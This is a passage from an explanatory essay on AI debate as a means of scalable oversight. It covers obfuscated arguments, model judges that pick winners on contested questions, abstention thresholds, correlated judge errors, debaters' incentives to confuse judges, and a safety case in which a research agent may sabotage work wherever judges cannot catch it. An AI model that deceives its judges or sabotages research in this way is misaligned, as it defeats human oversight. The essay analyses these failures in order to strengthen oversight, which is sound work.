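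The evidence that obfuscation is a general problem is limited. The researchers studied only physics and didn't systematically check whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters had many other ways to confuse the judge. AI systems might be better than people at building such arguments, or at finding the errors in them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which describes how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, still treats obfuscation as the main reason a debate might reach a different result from a full examination of the argument.

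### Ideas the judge doesn't have

Bob may know exactly where Alice goes wrong and still be unable to explain it to the judge. In 2024, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed this problem with a user called bhauth in the comments on a summary of the company's safety research.

In bhauth's example, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something into the box, it works, and your boss is impressed. If you propose testing whether other machines can run forever, the inventor points to the sun, which has never stopped producing energy, as far as anyone can tell.

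Shah replied that the boss doesn't have to understand why perpetual motion is impossible. You could divide your argument into three claims: that energy can't be created or destroyed, that electricity is a form of energy, and that the box has no infinite source of energy. The inventor must reject one of these claims, or deny that together they rule out an endless supply. The debate then continues on that one point. If the inventor rejects the first claim, you could divide it further, into how often scientists have tested it and what they found. Shah thought it plausible that the dispute would soon reach something fairly concrete, such as the result of an experiment the boss could run.

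bhauth didn't think a practical number of experiments could support such a general conclusion unless the boss already had ideas such as potential energy and entropy. Without those, someone would have to consider every type of machine separately. And if the boss asks what energy is and can't understand the answer, dividing the argument into claims about energy won't help.

Pointing to the scientific consensus might persuade the boss, but only about ideas that scientists already accept. An AI system that knew more than any scientist might rely on ideas that no authority had confirmed. Shah still thought a larger debate could probably settle the matter, though he found it harder to describe how that debate would go.

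His best reply is that the gap between debaters and judge doesn't have to be so large. He doesn't expect debaters to have ideas that a judge can't understand even with unlimited time and explanation, and he would build up to more capable systems in a way that keeps the gap small. bhauth answered that such gaps are already a major problem in arguments between people. But people rarely get unlimited time to explain themselves, so their failures to understand each other don't show that a judge with unlimited time would fail too.

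Shah is right that a judge can settle a dispute without understanding all of it, as the judge of the receipts does without knowing accounting. Limited time is a more serious problem. When a debater replaces an expert's idea with steps a layperson can follow, the argument gets longer and errors become easier to hide. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about icebergs had more than 20 steps, and only one branch had reached a point the judge could check. To make another part convincing, the debater would probably have had to go back and discuss gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. Shah himself expected that dividing up the perpetual motion claim would probably lead to obfuscated arguments.

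### Questions with no agreed way to check

Other disputes would remain even if the judge understood everything. Suppose a virus will paralyse four patients unless they receive bone marrow from a fifth, but taking the marrow would paralyse the fifth. Two debaters could agree on the medical facts and still disagree about whether the doctors should take the marrow. Dividing the question may only produce smaller moral questions, such as whether harming someone is worse than failing to help.

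*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes "good human input", meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked to judge. In a 2025 discussion of the safety case, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, worried that debates would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before. A judge might answer in confusion, or a debater might find an unfamiliar argument that tricked the judge. People usually deal with unfamiliar questions through philosophy, which is slow. Dai also thinks its conclusions depend on where it started, because people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He doubts that such a fragile process could withstand AI systems trying hard to influence it.

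Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, broadly agreed with these concerns. He hoped to find debate rules that would report uncertainty when questions differed too much from those that people usually judge well. He compared this to physics before relativity and quantum mechanics. Newton's theory was wrong at extreme speeds and very small scales, but physicists could say where they had tested it, and they noticed its limits long before they had a replacement. AI debaters might likewise be able to convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where the judge's theory is reliable, even if they can't explain the better theory. People would then get no answer to that question, which Irving admitted would be acceptable only if they could manage without one.

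Dai replied that people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where the theories are reliable. He also expected disastrous results if an AI system answered every physics question with Newton's theory, especially if somebody was trying to exploit the errors. Irving thought the problems Dai raised were less likely to matter than Dai did, but he wasn't at all confident in his own answer.

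Irving's comparison works best when a question has an answer that people can't yet reach. Physicists could check the predictions of Newton's theory against measurements, but people have no similar way to check when their moral intuitions have stopped being reliable. Another participant in the discussion said ethics is one of the subjects with no true answer to discover, where people can only deliberate and decide what they want. If that is right, a debate may still help a judge understand a moral choice, but the judge's verdict can't be correct in the way a verdict about receipts can.

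It would be useful if judges at least recognized such questions. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with a "no-consensus" benchmark, a set of questions on which people are likely to disagree. Its ten groups include moral dilemmas like the one about the virus, matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and unsolved questions such as whether parallel universes exist. For most of the groups with data on people's answers, the researchers kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer.

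Five language models first answered the questions directly and could say that a question was debatable. Then two copies of a model debated each question for three rounds, and a third copy either picked the winner or declared a tie. The table shows how much less often each model was neutral when judging debates than when answering directly. For the last column, the researchers also had each model judge debates between copies of the other four.

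| Model | Moral dilemmas, change in points | Controversial questions, change in points | Unsolved questions, change in points | Ties declared as judge, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −57 | −75 | −85 | 8–11% |
| GPT-4o | −53 | −58 | −52 | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −30 | −71 | −59 | 20–27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3 | −35 | −28 | 62–65% |
| Mistral 7B | −67 | −59 | −58 | 32–38% |

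A model that labeled a question debatable when asked directly often picked a winner after judging a debate about it. How often a debate ended in a tie depended mostly on the judge model and hardly at all on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues infer that the judges were sticking to views they already had.

The result doesn't prove the judges believed the winning answers, since they may only have thought one side argued better. Neutrality also isn't always right. For example, the benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it belongs there. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the wide range in the last column is a reason not to treat a model's tie as evidence that a question has no agreed answer, or its verdict as evidence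 that it has one.

### Telling a stall from a wrong verdict

A judge who doesn't recognize that a debate has stalled may confidently reach a wrong verdict instead of ruling that neither side has made its case. The boss who saw the box produce electricity had no reason to suspect a stall, because he thought he had seen the answer.

He could have asked whether he would have seen anything different if the inventor were wrong. A box with a hidden battery would also have powered the device for a while, so what he saw was about equally likely either way and should have left his credence almost unchanged. Checking receipt 389 can help the judge choose, because if it shows $18, Bob's figure of $108 can't be right. If nothing the judge has checked favours one answer over the other, the debate has stalled, even if the judge feels sure.

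A debate has probably also stalled when one debater doubts every step of the other's argument equally. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report noticed that the honest debater did this in the debate about the ball. Anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false could have done the same. The judge still can't tell who is right, because a dishonest debater can also doubt every step of a sound argument. An objection to one particular step gives the judge something to test, and the judge does have to test it, because critics trained to win sometimes bluff.

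A supervisor could also rerun the debate with new debaters, or with the speaking order reversed. If the verdict changes, the arguments probably didn't settle the question. A judge who would give the same verdict whatever the debaters said is probably relying on prior beliefs. The judge's confidence is weak evidence that the debate settled the question, since people who judged the COVID-19 debates were often overconfident. Impressive arguments are weak evidence too, and Carro and colleagues suggest warning human judges that models can argue well for positions they don't hold.

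Repeating a debate won't expose a bias that affects every judge in the same way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests for such biases by having six models judge debates about who committed a crime, with changes meant to trigger a particular bias. Because each story has a true culprit, the researchers can tell when a verdict is wrong. To run the same check on moral questions, people would first have to agree on the answers.

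## Should the judge suspend judgment?

What a judge should believe and whether the judge should rule are separate questions. At the end of a stalled debate, the judge may have no idea who is right and still have to name a winner. A football referee who couldn't see whether the ball crossed the goal line must likewise make a call before play can resume.

### Suspension, credence and verdict

Richard Feldman's advice that peers who disagree should suspend judgment was about what they should believe. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending takes more than having no belief. For example, most people have never had a belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they weren't suspending judgment about it before somebody raised the question.

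Someone can think about a question and form no belief about it without suspending judgment. Friedman imagines two readers who consider whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The second starts going over what he knows about her, but the plumber interrupts and he drops the question. Neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is itself an attitude, a settled indecision about a question. A judge who gives up halfway through a transcript, like the second reader, hasn't suspended judgment.

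Suspending judgment also differs from having a credence of 0.5. Friedman notes that people can suspend judgment while favouring one answer, so a judge could be 70% confident in Alice's answer without having decided that it is true. Other philosophers identify suspension with a middling credence, and on one view any precise credence between 0 and 1 counts as suspension. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) disputes one of Friedman's arguments against that view. If that view is right, a judge suspends judgment after nearly every debate, so a judge who rules only when they haven't suspended would almost never rule.

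Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* that someone who suspends judgment on a question is still inquiring into it and stays alert to information that might answer it. A judge who suspends judgment has a reason to ask for more, such as another round, a document or a second judge's opinion.

Returning an undecided verdict is an act, and a judge can do it while believing one of the answers. Similarly, a juror may read the newspaper, become convinced that the defendant is guilty, and still vote to acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved it. Flamini (2024) argues that "suspending judgment" sometimes refers to a mental act that is also compatible with belief.

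| The judge's situation | Credence in Alice's answer | Suspending judgment? | Suitable ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't read the transcript | 50% | No | None yet |
| Has read it and can't tell who is right | 50% | Yes | Undecided, or a guess if the rules require a winner |
| Favours Alice but wants to see a document she cites | 70% | Yes | Alice or undecided, depending on the cost of a mistake |
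| Already knew the answer, which neither debater proved | 95% | No | Alice if the question is who is right, undecided if it is who proved their case |

Bowman imagines a judge who reports 50-50 because the better debater hasn't made a complete case. That judge may be using a credence to express a verdict. If the judge thinks the better debater is more likely to be right, they should report 60% or 70%, so that their credence reflects what they learned, and separately rule that the debate is undecided.

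### The case for an undecided verdict

In the debate design that Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted for Anthropic and New York University, a debate can end undecided if neither side gives the judge a complete and convincing argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists this feature as "graceful failures". It is a response to obfuscated arguments, which a judge who must choose has to accept or reject without knowing whether they contain an error.

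In this design, the judge considers the whole transcript and doesn't have to rule on a single crux. Bowman and Lanham expect this to make debates less brittle, but they also expect that some questions will take an enormous amount of work to resolve and that others will perhaps be impossible. The judge can honestly return an undecided verdict on those questions.

The update's experiments didn't test letting the judge suspend judgment. A version of Claude 2 argued for each of two answers to a question about a hidden story, and the judge had to pick one. Training the judge alongside the debater raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. The experiments don't show whether the judge, if allowed, would have declined to rule on the questions it got wrong.

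When a judge should decline depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right verdict scores +1, a wrong one −4 and no verdict 0. If the judge's credence in the likelier answer is *p*, the expected score from ruling is

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4,

which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.8. More generally, if a wrong verdict costs *k* points, the judge should rule only above *k*/(*k* + 1). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

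The same arithmetic applies to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes deducting marks this way in tests of language models and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, because under ordinary marking a model never scores better by saying "I don't know" than by guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, giving +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

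Scoring no verdict as 0 is also a choice, and a different score would change the threshold. If an undecided question goes to experts who always answer correctly but charge the equivalent of half a point, declining to rule is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the judge should rule only when more than 90% confident. If declining means missing a deadline, which loses 0.5 points, the judge should rule when more than 70% confident. If missing the deadline loses more than 1.5 points, the judge should always rule, because even a coin toss between two answers, one of which must be right, has an expected score of −1.5.

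A threshold doesn't help much if judges misjudge how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of success. In the 507-person study of debates about science, even verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right only 75% of the time. With a penalty of 4, those verdicts would score −0.25 on average, so a supervisor would do better to ignore them all.

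Model judges may also fail to apply a threshold they are given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models and told them to answer only if their chance of being correct was above a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct.

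Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had never answered.

These models were answering questions, not judging debates. Still, it seems safer to have a model judge report a credence and let the supervisor apply the threshold. The supervisor may have to correct those credences separately for each subject. When Moon corrected the models' credences using one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another, the results were worse than with the "I abstain" line.

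### The case for ruling anyway

In training, an individual verdict matters much less than the average of many. Suppose judges pick the true answer 60% of the time, and a debater earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The defender of the true answer then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per debate, and the defender of the false one averages −0.2, so training favours true answers. Judges who followed the 80% rule would rule on none of these debates, and the debaters would get no feedback. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on this averaging when it says that judges' random errors should cancel out over training.

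Averaging can also settle a single debate. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability

∑ᵢ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, *i*) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges out of 101. None of the judges could reach 80% alone, but if they had all declined for that reason, the supervisor would have had no votes to count. So the threshold should apply to the supervisor's credence after the count, and not to each judge's.

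The supervisor can also work out which votes are too close to accept. If the two answers start out equally likely, each vote in the leading answer's margin multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A 52–49 vote is a lead of three, which gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. A 53–48 vote is a lead of five, which gives about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. With a threshold of 80%, the supervisor should accept the second result and call the first undecided.

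This assumes the judges' errors are independent. In the next table, a fifth of debates depend on an appealing fallacy that misleads most people. The average judge is still right 60% of the time.

| Kind of debate | Share of debates | One judge is right | Majority of 101 judges is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | more than 99.9% |
| Turns on the fallacy | 20% | 20% | less than 0.1% |
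| All debates | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The majority is now right 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding thousands more judges wouldn't help. The vote margin doesn't reveal the mistake either. In debates that depend on the fallacy, judges vote for the false answer by about 81 to 20, and a supervisor who thought their errors were independent would be almost certain that this answer was true.

Training makes this worse. When a debate depends on the fallacy, the expected score for defending the true answer is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Debaters therefore learn to bring the fallacy in wherever they can, and the share of debates that depend on it will rise above a fifth.

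Two papers give reasons to expect shared errors in practice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate may fail on AI safety research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Allowing undecided verdicts would solve this problem only if judges felt unsure in the cases where they make the same mistake, but an appealing fallacy makes them feel sure.

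Discussion among the judges can also remove the warning that a close vote gives. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI models voted on whether pieces of code were correct and then discussed them. Before the discussion, a rule that applied only to close votes corrected some mistakes and introduced none. After one round, no close votes remained, so the rule could never apply.

### What a draw is worth to a debater

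Undecided verdicts also change the debaters' incentives. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Bob is defending a false answer and has a 30% chance of winning if the judge can follow the debate, so he expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If he makes the debate so unclear that the judge won't decide, he gets 0. Alice expects 0.4 from a clear debate, so she has an incentive to keep it clear, but Bob may be able to confuse the judge on his own.

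Requiring a winner doesn't remove Bob's motive to confuse the judge, because if a confused judge guesses at random, Bob still expects 0, the same as from a draw. The effect of allowing draws depends on how confused judges would otherwise rule. If they would pick the true answer 60% of the time, Bob would expect −0.2 without draws, so allowing draws makes confusing the judge more attractive to him. But if his confusing argument is convincing enough to win 70% of the time, he would expect 0.4 without draws, and allowing draws reduces that to 0. Obfuscated arguments can be convincing as well as confusing, which is a good reason for Anthropic's design to permit undecided verdicts.

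A debater can benefit from confusion even when nobody ever declares a draw. In Anthropic's experiments, a debater's main reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, which is zero when the judge finds them equally likely. The logarithmic reward that Michael and colleagues used has a stranger effect. Suppose a clear debate leaves the judge 90% sure of the winner. A debater with a 70% chance of winning then expects

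0.7 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.10,

but a judge left at 50-50 gives each debater log₂ 0.5 = −1. So even the favourite does slightly better if the judge learns nothing.

One remedy is to penalize both debaters for a draw. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a debater with probability *w* of winning a clear debate has an expected score of 2*w* − 1. A penalty of 1 − 2*w* is therefore just enough to remove that debater's gain from a draw.

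| Chance of winning a clear debate | Expected reward from a clear debate | Charge that removes the gain from a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Debaters with the weakest cases need the largest penalty to deter them from causing a draw. With a penalty of 1, a draw is as bad as a loss, so nobody gains by causing one. But the penalty also applies to Alice. If Bob still confuses the judge, a penalty of 0.4 takes her from an expected score of 0.4 to −0.4. This does give her a reason to make her argument easier to check, which is what the supervisor wants.

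Penalizing draws does more harm on questions that the evidence can't settle. There, both debaters would prefer a coin toss, which scores 0 on average, to a draw, which scores -0.4, so both gain by making the judge feel surer than the evidence justifies. The penalty makes sense when the supervisor knows that the judge could reach the answer, as with practice questions chosen for that purpose. Penalizing only the debater who caused the confusion would be fairer, but the judge often can't tell a long, sound argument from an obfuscated one.

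Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action. Suppose Alice wants to install a software update and Bob opposes it. If an undecided verdict counts as a win for Bob, Alice has no reason to confuse the judge, but Bob has more reason to. With his 30% chance of winning a clear debate, he expects to score −0.4 from one. A confusing debate now gives him 1 instead of 0, so his gain from confusion rises from 0.4 to 1.4.

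This may be acceptable if blocking a good update does little harm. If a good update has a value of 1, a bad one -4 and no update 0, the supervisor should install only when at least 80% sure that the update is good. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update repairs, every day of delay does harm, and the threshold should be lower. The burden of proof should therefore depend on how much harm each mistake would do, not on which debater is proposing something.

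Supervisors can also separate the debaters' rewards from their own decisions. They could require a winner for training but refuse to act on any verdict below 80%. The debaters would then still get feedback from weak verdicts. This wouldn't correct an error that the judges share.

A judge could also leave individual points undecided instead of the whole debate. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) rules separately on each challenge and its rebuttal, and may mark a pair "unresolved". Confusion over one point then need not affect the rulings on the others, though a clever debater would try to confuse the judge about the most important one.

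### Answers that survive some mistakes

Irving hoped that debate rules could report uncertainty about questions too unlike those that people judge well. He took a step toward this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He assumes that people answer most of the small questions in a debate correctly but get a fraction *ε* of them wrong, and that nobody knows which ones.

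In his protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions with whatever he likes, as long as the set is at most a fraction *ε* of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of that size.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices and assumes that its staff misread at most 1% of them, or ten. Alice claims that at least 50 of one customer's 100 invoices are overdue. If the staff would read 65 as overdue, Alice wins, because Bob can change only ten of those readings, which leaves 55. She loses if they would read 55 as overdue, because he can bring the number down to 45.

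Alice's loss doesn't show that her claim is false. To find out, the supervisor could run the debate again with someone defending the opposite claim, that fewer than 50 invoices are overdue. An opponent could now change ten readings the other way, raising the count from 55 to 65, so this claim fails too. The supervisor should then report that the answer is uncertain. In this example, the protocol supports Alice's claim if the staff would read 60 or more invoices as overdue, supports the opposite claim if they would read 39 or fewer that way, and leaves everything in between undecided.

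Bob has to commit in advance to the set of questions on which he rejects the human answer, or he could reject whatever answer hurt him. The full list would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins. Whenever a question comes up, the supervisor restarts this copy and asks it whether to reject the human answer. Testing the copy on a sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. But Bob would have to work out a good policy before knowing how the debate will go.

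Irving also points out that *ε* could be a fraction of two different collections of questions. One is the questions that people normally answer. Trained debaters may steer towards questions so unusual that together they make up less than 1% of that collection. Bob could then reject every human answer in the debate, just as he could reject all the readings for a customer with only eight invoices. No claim would survive, and the protocol would end in uncertainty about anything sufficiently unfamiliar. This is safe, but it may rule out the questions people most need help with.

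The other collection is the questions that trained debaters raise, which a supervisor can observe. Bob could then reject only 1% of those. But the supervisor would have to assume that people answer 99% of these unusual questions correctly, which is much harder to believe.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested that, in some cases, a larger and more expert team with more time could check a sample of the answers. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how cautious the system could be while still making progress, but not how often people are wrong.

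Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, but manipulation can lead many people to make the same mistake. Letting Bob choose the worst possible set of errors accounts for manipulation only if the total stays below *ε*, and a debater who is good at manipulating people could push it above that.

The newer debate rules in the institute's safety case return no answer when small changes in the probabilities fed into the debate would change the outcome. For example, if approval requires 80% and the judges' estimates imply 81%, a slight error in one estimate could reverse the result. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the rules are therefore safe for every question but useful only for those with stable answers.

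### How much error is tolerable

The safety case describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The agent works only on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because people should have fewer systematic biases about these than about value judgments.

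This is meant to be a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, and the company retrains the agent after every *k* decisions, then *ρk* must be small compared with the total at stake. For example, if each decision can lose at most $100 and the company retrains the agent after every 50, an error that retraining corrects could cost at most $5,000.

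The safety case assumes that the agent may be trying to sabotage the research and makes its errors wherever the judges can't catch them. The company then has to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, it makes about ten bad ones, which is tolerable if sabotage takes 50 but not if it takes five. The calculation fails if separate runs can coordinate, which copies of the same system might manage even without communicating.

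The finished paper faces a stricter test. The company holds several debates about whether the paper is true and uses it only if it passes all of them, which puts the burden of proof on the paper. Suppose a true paper passes a debate 95% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. If the results are independent, a false paper passes five debates about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) and a true one about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the company rejects nearly a quarter of its true papers in order to stop almost all the false ones. But if a false paper passes one debate by exploiting a bias that every judge shares, it will probably pass all five.

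In a high-stakes setting, one bad action could be disastrous, so *Z* is 1. To keep the chance of any bad action among 1,000 below about 1%, the agent would have to err no more than once in 100,000 actions. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were wrong 12% of the time, even though they could rely on verified quotations. It would be hard to use judges like these to establish that an agent errs so rarely, although their error rate isn't the same as the agent's.

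Retraining would also come too late to undo the damage. An agent might behave well throughout training and then cause harm on the one occasion when it mattered. The safety case suggests having debaters examine many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but says this would solve only part of the problem. Its argument applies only to low-stakes uses, and even there the researchers don't consider it strong with current techniques.

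## What happens when the debaters are allowed to change their minds?

A debater who has to defend one answer to the end can't admit that its opponent has persuaded it. Some researchers have dropped that rule and instead ask two AI advisers to look for the right answer together, allowing either to adopt the other's answer. If both are honest and reason well, one might expect them to eventually agree, and a theorem from 1976 gives conditions under which they must.

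### Should honest advisers end up agreeing?

Robert Aumann proved that two honest people can't agree to disagree about a claim if they meet three conditions. Both must be Bayesians, who start with probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem. They must have a common prior, meaning they would give everything the same probability if neither had learned anything yet. Their current probabilities for the claim must also be common knowledge, so that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The two probabilities must then be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

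Suppose Alice and Bob each see the toss of a different fair coin, and a ticket's chance of winning depends on both coins. It is 2/3 if only Alice's coin lands heads, 1/3 if only Bob's does, 1 if both do and 0 if neither does. They tell each other only their estimates of that chance, not how their coins landed. Alice sees heads and Bob sees tails. Alice doesn't know how Bob's coin landed, so she averages 1 and 2/3 and says 83%. Bob's estimate was 33%, but he can work out from hers that her coin landed heads, so he says 67%. Alice can now work out that his landed tails, and she changes her estimate to 67% too.

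With more complicated evidence, the exchange might take many rounds, but *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves a limit on how many. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their probabilities, they need at most 1/(*δε*²) messages to be within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. To get within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need no more than 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. Before proving this, Aaronson suspected that the exchange could take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people go on disagreeing.

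The proof uses the average square of Alice and Bob's estimates. As long as there is at least a *δ* chance that their estimates are more than *ε* apart, each message raises this average by more than *δε*². The square of a probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(*δε*²) times.

Such a conversation is very different from a debate. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice thinks the chance is 90%. Before Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90% on average. If she expected it to be lower after he combined her knowledge with his, she would already have a reason to lower her own.

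### Does lasting disagreement mean that someone is lying?

If two advisers talk for a long time and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. Dishonesty is only one possible reason. In an assigned debate, the debaters aren't reporting their probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply. Aaronson mentions people who argue "out of sport rather than a desire for truth" as one reason the theorem might not apply to real disagreements.

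Two copies of one model that answer freely have nearly the same prior, because they have the same weights. If they read the same question, they also have the same evidence, and ideal reasoners with the same prior and evidence would agree before either spoke. When the copies give different answers, the likely reason is chance, since models usually generate words partly at random. If they still disagree after reading each other's reasoning, one may have made a mistake that the other's argument didn't expose. A judge would have grounds to suspect dishonesty only if tests showed that honest copies nearly always converge on questions of that kind.

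Two models from different companies may never have had a common prior, so they can disagree honestly. Aaronson argues that if two people's priors differ because they had different friends or kindergarten teachers, they had the same prior before that influence, so the influence is just evidence that one of them received. Earlier still, the two people differ in their genes, and he asks how much anyone should trust an opinion that they would have reversed if their genes had been different. Similarly, if a model would hold the opposite view had another company trained it, it has a reason to be less confident.

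Real models aren't ideal Bayesians either. Aaronson describes a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/*ε*⁶, which is already a million when *ε* is 0.1. He says it isn't practical.

Agreement doesn't show that the advisers have found the truth, either. Suppose the ticket wins only if both coins land the same way up. Alice and Bob each say 50%, so they agree at once, although the two coins together would settle the question. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that experts who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach if they shared everything, provided each new piece of information adds less the more they already know. Two copies with the same mistaken belief could share everything and still be wrong.

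### How Disagreement Resolution works

Jiang and colleagues designed a procedure called Disagreement Resolution, based on how mediators help people settle disputes. One of their models was double crux, a technique in which two people look for a claim that both their views depend on, so that either would change their mind about the main question if they changed their mind about that claim. The procedure works as follows:

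1. Two advisers answer a question separately and explain their reasoning. The discussion goes ahead if their answers differ.
2. Each adviser reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and says how confident it is.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. If not, the advisers repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns.
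5. The judge reads the result and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both advisers accept.

Jiang and colleagues describe the crux as the central mechanism, but they prompt for every conflict without asking which one the main question depends on. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to let advisers compare their reasoning and change their minds, but it doesn't show how much finding a crux contributes.

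In one example, the advisers had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and choose the correct intermediate result from a list. GPT-4o chose 6. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. They swapped answers in the first turn and swapped back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o returned to 3/7, and Claude kept 3/7 after finding that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens.

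The missing seven is a crux that any judge could check. When the two models debated the same puzzle with fixed answers, Claude also pointed it out, and the judge ruled correctly even though GPT-4o didn't concede. The cooperative discussion could easily have gone wrong. If GPT-4o had kept its answer of 6 in the first turn, when Claude switched to it, they would have agreed on the wrong answer and stopped.

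A discussion can end in a truth consensus, where both advisers hold the right answer; an agreement trap, where both hold the wrong one; or a disagreement collapse, where they still disagree when the turns run out. Every debate with fixed sides ends in a disagreement collapse.

### When cooperation should beat debate

These endings determine how often the judge is right. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts an answer on which the advisers agree. If they don't agree, let *b* be the chance that the judge picks one of their two answers, and *q* the chance that this pick is right. Then, slightly simplified,

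accuracy ≈ *a* × P(truth consensus) + *b* × *q* × P(disagreement collapse).

When both debaters agree on a wrong answer (an "agreement trap"), the judge is almost never right, because that would mean overruling both of them. If 62% of discussions end in agreement on the right answer, 36% in an agreement trap and 2% in disagreement, a judge who always accepts agreement and otherwise tosses a coin is right 63% of the time.

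In Theorem 3, Jiang and colleagues state that Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. They measure calibration by *β*, the adviser's Brier score (lower is better). Suppose each adviser ends up at least 50% confident in its answer. Each wrong answer then scores at least 0.5² = 0.25, so the adviser can be wrong at most 4*β* of the time. Both advisers are therefore right at least 1 − 8*β* of the time. If a very weak judge is right after only half of debates, Disagreement Resolution is certain to be more accurate when *β* is below 1/16.

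(The published lemma uses the adviser's confidence in the true answer. An adviser that was certain of the false answer would then have a perfect score, and the bound would fail. The argument works if *β* measures the adviser's confidence in its own answer, as it does in the experiment.)

However, the theorem can't guarantee much about the advisers in the experiment. They reported low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers treated as 25%, 50% and 75%. Even an adviser that was always right and always reported high confidence would have a *β* of (1 − 0.75)² = 1/16, so no adviser's *β* could fall below the threshold.

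The proof also assumes that a judge who can't answer a question can only guess which debater is right. This leaves out the kind of help the debaters gave the judge of the 1,024 receipts.

### Did the advisers find the truth?

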